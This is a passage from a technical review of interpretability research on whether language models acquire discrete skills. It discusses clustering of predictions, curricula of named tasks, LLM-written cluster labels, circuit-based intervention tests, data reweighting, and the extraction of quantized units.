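| Data | How people had grouped it | Number of groups | Share of possible arrows present |
|---|---|---|---|
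| Alpaca, a set of instructions | Type of instruction, such as "list", "edit" or "calculate" | 38 | 97.4% |
| Pile of Law | Source of the legal text | 31 | 3.9% |
| Natural Instructions | Category of task | 23 in one experiment, 59 in another | 42.7% |

When Alpaca instructions were divided into 38 types by their opening verb, training on almost any type helped with almost every other type. A random division of the data would produce the same pattern. Balancing the training data across the types improved the average loss by only 0.007 compared with random sampling. The opening verb therefore seems to be a poor guide to what the model has to learn, so a clustering method that doesn't find a "list" cluster and an "edit" cluster is not necessarily at fault.

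However, the arrows can hide real differences between groups. If all the examples share a format, learning it will lower the loss on all of them, whatever other skills each group needs.

Some named tasks draw on several skills at once. One model was trained equally on writing questions in Spanish, writing them in English, and answering questions in both languages. Its loss on Spanish question writing was 4.1% lower than that of a model trained on that task alone, though it was trained on a quarter as many examples of the task. Spanish question writing probably draws on both knowledge of Spanish and the ability to write questions. A method that separated these two skills perfectly might have no cluster for "Spanish question writing", and it would be a mistake to count this as a missed skill.

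### Ninety-one named tasks in the order models learn them

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) start from named skills and do no clustering. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones. One composite task, turning "run" into "RUNNING", combines producing the "-ing" form with writing in capitals. Their *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis* is that models learn skills in a stable order, and learn simple skills before the composite skills that combine them.

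The researchers tested the tasks on about 20 checkpoints of each model. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion weights. A task "emerges" at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a threshold. With the threshold at 80%, the researchers compared the order of emergence in 45 pairs of models by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean correlation was 0.81, and the range was 0.64 to 0.93. Copying emerged early, followed by changes of case, word forms and then translation. Harder and composite tasks mostly emerged at the end.

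Agreement was much weaker when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best accuracy on the task, with mean correlations of 0.50 to 0.53 and a lowest value of 0.08. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own poor best score early, without being able to do the task. Another possible reason is that they tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place. If two models fail on the same 30 of 90 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders, the correlation is still 0.69. Part of the 0.81 correlation may therefore come from models failing on the same tasks, an effect that a relative threshold would mostly remove.

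In 54 of the 76 cases the researchers counted, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it came before one of its parts, and in 3 it came before both. With two parts and no ties, a random order would put the composite last only a third of the time, so the tendency is real, though ties and composites that no model learned make it look stronger than it is. The 3 complete reversals all involved finding a first letter. In the published examples, the simple task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites start from a single word or name, so what people call one skill may be two different problems for the model.

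For each named task, Liu and colleagues also averaged a model's activations over prompts it had answered correctly. They then predicted a composite task's accuracy over training from the accuracy of tasks with similar average activations. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation. When they predicted from simple tasks only, the average error rose in every model, by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the predictions' success therefore came from other composite tasks, some of which are nearly the same as the task being predicted (for instance, forming a plural in capitals and in lower case).

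These results show that named skills can predict how training will go, but not that a model has one unit for each name, since any set of tasks that runs from easy to hard might emerge in a similar order. Liu and colleagues say that the tasks may not be the smallest units of the model's computation. With 91 tasks and about 20 checkpoints, several tasks will also emerge at the same checkpoint, and clustering tasks by when they are learned would merge them.

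Their tasks could, however, provide an answer to the second question. Researchers could mix samples from all 53 simple tasks, cluster them by gradient or susceptibility, and count how many tasks have a cluster that is homogeneous and fairly complete. Each task would need several differently worded prompts, because otherwise a method could separate the tasks by their wording.

### Labels written by a language model

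When there are hundreds of clusters and no known labels, someone has to write the descriptions. *ConceptX* (2022) presents a system that first compares clusters with established categories automatically, so that people don't have to label those again. Annotators then judge whether a cluster represents a meaningful concept. Newer work often uses a language model to write the labels, as Gordon and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.5.

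A language model asked what a cluster's examples have in common will nearly always give an answer that reads well, even if the cluster is incoherent. If 80% of a cluster's members share a theme and the model is shown five at random, there is a 33% chance that all five fit the theme, in which case the label will mention no exceptions. The chance is probably higher if the model is shown the five closest to the centre. When the examples don't fit one theme, the model can join two themes with "or", or give a label as broad as "punctuation in technical text".

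Checking that a label fits a cluster's members is not enough, because it may also fit many samples outside the cluster. Suppose "punctuation in technical text" fits 95% of members and 60% of other samples, while "commas between items in a list of chemicals" fits 80% of members and 5% of other samples. A judge who used the broad label to sort an equal mix of members and non-members would be right 67.5% of the time. With the narrow label, the judge would be right 87.5% of the time, even though that label fits fewer members.

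A good check would give a second judge, either a person or another model, the label and a set of unseen samples, half from outside the cluster, to sort by whether they belong. The outside samples should have the same next tokens and come from the same kinds of text, or the judge could succeed on surface clues. Random groups should also be labeled and tested this way. If their labels sort samples nearly as well as the real clusters' labels, the labels are no evidence for the clusters.

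Labels from fixed rules avoid fluent guesses but have other problems. POLCA's rule treats the predicted token and each of the three tokens before it separately. If 70% of a cluster's members have a comma one place back and 70% have a noun two places back, as few as 40% might have both. Kangaslahti and colleagues also acknowledge that their hand-refined labels are hard to verify automatically.

### When a cluster and a name disagree

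A cluster that matches no named skill may be noise, since clustering algorithms return groups from any data and many published clusters and atoms have no clear theme. Liu and colleagues note that the discovered units often do not correspond to interpretable skills, which they consider a practical problem for the theory of quanta.

The other view is that the model does not use people's categories. Dalvi and colleagues call clusters that people can't explain "uninterpretable", but acknowledge that BERT may have learned relations that people cannot grasp. A named distinction can also lack a cluster because the model has not learned it. For example, two uses of a comma that a grammarian would distinguish may fall in the same cluster. The Alpaca result is the clearest case of a human grouping that made little difference to learning.

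Both views can explain almost any single mismatch, so researchers need tests where the two views predict different results. A noise cluster should not reappear in a new sample of text. If a cluster does reappear, researchers can train a simple classifier on half of its members and check whether the classifier can distinguish the other half from other samples with the same next token. If it can, the cluster follows some regularity in the text, even if nobody can describe it.

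A third test uses the definition of a skill in *Skill-it!*, a set of examples where training on some improves the model on the rest. Researchers could train a copy of the model on half of an unnamed cluster, then compare its improvement on the other half with its improvement on similar samples outside the cluster. They could do the same for the named category. If the other half improved clearly more than the outside samples for the unnamed cluster but not for the named category, the human category would be the more likely source of the mismatch. The comparison with outside samples is essential because training on a random part of a dataset usually improves the model on the rest too.

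For gradient clusters, this test is partly circular, because when two samples have similar gradients, a small training step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. The test would be more informative for clusters from activations or loss curves, or for gradient clusters after enough training for the gradients to have changed.

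## Testing whether a cluster corresponds to a mechanism

A cluster can be coherent, stable and easy to name even if its members do not all depend on the same mechanism. The members may share only a feature of their input, a next token or the point in training when the model learned them. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to change something inside the model and check which predictions get worse.

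### The intervention test

Researchers split the cluster's members in half and use one half to find the parts of the model that matter for the model's predictions on that half. They then disable those parts, for instance by setting their activations to zero or to an average value, and measure how much the loss rises on the other half and on samples outside the cluster. If the cluster corresponds to a mechanism, the loss should rise sharply on the other half and barely change outside the cluster.

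Running the test on two clusters at once can also show how they are related. Suppose cluster A contains single-digit additions and cluster B contains additions with a carry. The table gives invented increases in loss, in nats.

| Relation | Disable A's parts: A, B | Disable B's parts: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | 2.0, 0.1 | 0.1, 2.0 |
| B builds on A | 2.0, 1.8 | 0.1, 2.0 |
| Same mechanism | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 2.0 |

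The last result could also mean that the disabled parts matter for nearly everything the model does, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found for circuits made of whole components. Testing a third group of unrelated samples would distinguish the two explanations.

The outside samples should have the same next tokens as the cluster, come from similar texts, and have a similar loss before the model is damaged. The loss matters because almost any damage to a model hurts a prediction it makes with 99% confidence, whereas a prediction at 5% may even improve by chance. QDG keeps only confident predictions, so comparing its clusters with ordinary text would make the clusters seem more specific than they are.

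Testing on held-out members matters because so many interventions are possible in a large model. The gradients of 50 samples in a model with 19 million weights are almost certainly linearly independent. If so, for any split of those samples into two groups of 25, some small weight change raises the loss on one group and, to first order, doesn't change the loss on the other. Even random groups would therefore pass a test that used the same samples to choose the intervention and to evaluate it.

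### Circuits for automatically discovered clusters

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) completed the first step for clusters that nobody had defined in advance. They clustered Pythia-70M's next-token predictions and then computed a circuit for each cluster. The circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features and error terms for what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

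They tried five kinds of signature: ordinary activations, feature activations, the estimated effect of each activation on the prediction, the estimated effect of each feature on the prediction, and gradients with respect to the weights. For the first four, they ran spectral clustering on 8,192 samples. For gradients, they used 100,000 samples, compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection, and used k-means because spectral clustering would have been too slow. As in QDG, they kept only confident predictions, with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 nats, and dropped repeats, though of two tokens rather than three. They report thousands of clusters but no exact count.

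To find a cluster's circuit, Marks and colleagues estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the loss. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature by the change in the feature. For a feature with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, switching it off should raise the loss by about −0.3 × (0 − 2) = 0.6 nats. They used a more accurate version that computes the gradient at ten points between the original activation and zero. They then averaged the effects over the cluster's members and kept the features with the largest averages.

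Marks and colleagues validated the method on a task chosen by people, subject-verb agreement, in four kinds of sentence. They measured a circuit's *faithfulness*, the share of the model's performance that remains when every feature outside the circuit takes its average value. Circuits with fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance on new sentences, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Disabling only a few of the circuit's features eliminated the model's ability to do the task. But the circuit they examined most closely, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had a faithfulness of only 0.21, because they kept it small enough to label by hand.

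They did not report these measurements for the discovered clusters, and they call evaluating those clusters and circuits an open problem. Instead, they published two annotated circuits and judged them by reading the features. They also did not report whether disabling a cluster's circuit leaves the model's behavior on samples outside the cluster unchanged. When the clusters come from estimated feature effects, samples in a cluster are also partly guaranteed to share a circuit, because the same estimates determine both.

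The two annotated circuits are evidence against a simple match between clusters and mechanisms. In cluster 475, the model predicts "to" before a verb. One set of features responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another responds to objects that come before "to", as in "They asked us to". These two routes remain largely separate up to the last layer.

In cluster 382, the model continues numbered sequences, as in QDG's cluster 50. It uses general features that map many numbers or letters to the next one, and narrower induction features that recognise a repeated label before a particular number, as in "Chapter 3". Marks and colleagues count these as distinct mechanisms too, but they could also be parts of a single mechanism, because some of the features combine to produce a later feature that turns 3 into 4.

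Averaging effects over a cluster can hide the fact that its members depend on different features. Suppose removing feature A raises the loss by 1 nat on only half the samples, and removing feature B raises it by 1 nat on only the other half. Each feature then has an average effect of 0.5 nats. The averages would be the same if removing each feature separately raised the loss by 0.5 nats on every sample. Researchers need the effects on individual samples to tell whether the cluster contains two groups.

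One mechanism can also serve several named tasks. Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") shared over 85% of their features. A method that put these sentences in separate clusters would reflect a grammatical distinction that makes little difference to how the model computes agreement.

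The same paper gives an example of a more complete intervention. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the answer perfectly. They then inspected the 67 features in its circuit and disabled 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. The intervention largely removed the influence of gender while preserving that of profession, but people had supplied both distinctions.

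### Changing the data that produce a structure

Researchers can also intervene on the training data. Susceptibilities predict how parts of a model respond when some samples get more weight. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet reverse the calculation. They choose a change in the model and work out which change in the data should produce it.

Let dh list small changes in the weight of different kinds of text in the data, and let χ be the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each part of the model. The predicted response is dμ = χ dh. For a desired response dμ, the smallest suitable change in the data is dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ.

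For example, suppose one head has susceptibilities of 2 and 1 to two kinds of text, and another has 1 and 2. To change the first head's response by 3 without affecting the second's, we change the weights of the two kinds of text by +2 and −1, since 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. If the heads respond almost identically, with susceptibilities of 2 and 1.9 for one and 1.9 and 2 for the other, the same result requires changes of about +15.4 and −14.6, which may be well beyond the range where the linear prediction holds.

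Wang and Murfet tested this on the 3-million-parameter model in which the second principal component of the susceptibilities had picked out the induction circuit. They weighted each training token based on its value on that component, so that tokens in strongly repeated sequences counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With higher weights they formed earlier, and models with a weight of four often had three induction heads, compared with one or two at the normal weight.

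Removing repeated sequences affected more than induction. It also changed the susceptibilities for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and the model had the highest loss on ordinary text of the four settings. Some of this is expected because repetition is so common. The experiment also doesn't establish that susceptibilities were needed. A simple program that finds repeated token pairs could have chosen nearly the same tokens, and none of the four settings used weights from such a program.

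In a second experiment, the models had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each type. Its answers on the missing strings show which rule it learned.

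Wang and Murfet compared susceptibilities in models that followed each rule and looked for training strings with large differences. They generated more strings of two types and trained 100 models on each new dataset.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings that are nested except for two extra closing brackets | 0.004 |
| More strings whose numbers of brackets differ by two and that spend much of their length with more closing than opening brackets | 0.497 |

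High accuracy means that the model checks nesting. Both sets of added strings moved the models in the predicted direction, although the strings have the same correct answer under the nesting and counting rules. Only the first set did so for the predicted reason. It raised the local learning coefficient of the nesting solution, making that solution more complex and so less favoured. The second set should have raised the coefficient of the counting solution, but it lowered both coefficients, and lowered the nesting solution's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for the linear approximation.

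These experiments are good evidence that susceptibilities can help predict which training data lead a structure to form, but they don't show that the structure produces the predictions in a cluster. Both experiments targeted structures identified in earlier work rather than clusters. Researchers could retrain Pythia-14M with less weight on one of its 510 clusters and check whether its predictions outside that cluster get worse, but choosing the weights by susceptibility would take a lot of computation. For the induction experiment, measuring enough susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

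### Extracting units from a training run

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) try to recover the quanta themselves and the connections between them. They define a quantum as a reusable computation that a model acquires suddenly and that each input either needs or does not need. A quantum may take the outputs of other quanta as input.

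In their theory, a model next learns the available quantum with the highest priority, p/κ. *Demand*, p, is the share of examples that need the quantum, and *conditional complexity*, κ, is the difficulty of learning it given what the model already knows. A quantum with p = 0.1 and κ = 1 has a priority of 0.1, so the model learns it before one with p = 0.3 and κ = 6, whose priority is 0.05. If learning the first quantum reduces the second's κ to 2, the second's priority rises to 0.15.

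To extract quanta, the researchers trained a three-layer transformer to turn digits into English, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". The training set had only 300 numbers. For each output word e and each interval t between checkpoints, they took the dot product of the word's gradient and the gradient of the total training loss, and scaled it by the learning rate. The result, P(e,t), estimates how much that interval's training reduced the loss on that word. They did this separately for each layer and then looked for an approximation of the form

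P(e,t) ≈ Σ<sub>q</sub> a<sub>q</sub>(e) ρ<sub>q</sub>(t).

a<sub>q</sub>(e) is 1 if word e uses quantum q and 0 otherwise, and the nonnegative function ρ<sub>q</sub>(t) describes when training improves that quantum. If ρ is (3, 0) over two intervals for one quantum and (0, 2) for another, a word that needs both has (3, 2). The method can therefore assign a polygenic sample to both quanta, unlike clustering by loss curves. It could still merge two quanta that the same layer learns at the same time.

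The researchers stopped adding quanta to a layer when the next one would explain less than 3% of the original variation in that layer, which left 13 in total. On new examples, these explained 45% to 53% of the variation in each layer. A decomposition of the same size without the on/off and nonnegative restrictions explained 75% to 79%. Around a fifth of the measured effects were negative, meaning that training made the word harder to predict, and the quanta cannot represent these. The assumption that quanta are either on or off therefore leaves out a substantial part of what happened during training.

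Minniti and colleagues then built a smaller model from the 13 quanta, with 35.7% as many weights as the transformer. It chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. Of its 39 small output components, 23 matched a simple description, such as a particular word or digit position, with an F1 score above 0.7 on new examples. Deleting the messages between quanta substantially damaged the smaller model.

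That intervention tests the replacement model, and the original transformer might produce the same words through a different mechanism. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to check for this, and to check whether the quanta are stable across runs. They have not yet applied the method to ordinary text. They also wrote a separate program with 20 quanta by hand and used it to guide a transformer's training, which raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 94.7%. This result shows that hand-written quanta can improve training, but it is little evidence about whether a model develops quanta on its own.

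### Skills that are spread out or depend on one another

Other experiments challenge the idea that skills are separable. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies how to make small models that have only a few chosen skills. On a synthetic task, networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of data to learn a narrow skill within it. This happened when skills depended on one another in a hierarchy, because the broad data taught the simpler skills first, which made the narrow one much faster to learn.

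They also tried to transfer skills from large models to small ones, partly by pruning (removing components), which is close to an intervention test on named skills. Skills were often not perfectly localised in a set of components that could be kept or removed, so removing one skill's components can damage another skill. The researchers also investigated a training penalty that pushes the desired skills into prunable components. Success with this penalty would show that a model can be made more modular, but not that it was modular to begin with.

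The choice of pruning method could account for some of the overlap. The online magazine RealKM (2025), in its summary of the work, notes that the researchers used a simple "greedy" strategy and could not rule out that a more sophisticated one would remove some skills while preserving others.

Dependence between skills is easier to reconcile with discrete units than overlap is. In the formal model of *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), for example, a network acquires a higher-level skill only after all its prerequisites. This is an assumption, not evidence about real networks, but it shows that a theory can have both discrete skills and a hierarchy. Such a theory has to drop the 2023 scaling theory's simpler assumption that quanta are independent.

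The hierarchy may also depend on the training data. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on parity tasks in which some "child" tasks combined a "parent" task with one more computation. They compared the order of learning in 96 parent-child pairs across three runs. The network never learned the child first when child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as their parents. It learned the child first in 7 pairs when child tasks appeared twice as often, and in 73 when they appeared five times as often. The order changed even though the tasks were the same, so the way people define a skill does not determine which other skills a model must learn before it.

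### How a unit could be distributed and still be real

A skill spread over many components may still be separable by a different intervention. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) on samples that need skill A and (1, −1) on samples that need skill B. The model computes the strength of A as half the sum of the two activations and the strength of B as half their difference, so each skill has a strength of 1 on the samples that need it.

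| Intervention | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set the first neuron to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 in absolute value |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Pruning neurons would make skills A and B look inseparable, but removing one direction eliminates A and leaves B intact. Minniti and colleagues similarly say that several quanta may share weights, provided researchers can still track what each quantum contributes.

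The network may also learn different skills at different times. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) notes that skills inside a neural network are not independent. But it argues that they can behave almost as if they were when their training frequencies are very different, because the network learns the common ones well before the rare ones. This could explain why a theory with separate quanta predicts learning curves even when the trained network has no separate modules. The argument does not help locate a skill in the trained network, and it applies less well to skills of similar frequency.

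The reply that units exist in some unspecified direction is very hard to refute. As with the 50 gradients, researchers who are free to choose any direction can separate almost any two small groups of samples. Directions chosen for real clusters should therefore pass the held-out test clearly more often than directions chosen for random groups with the same next tokens.
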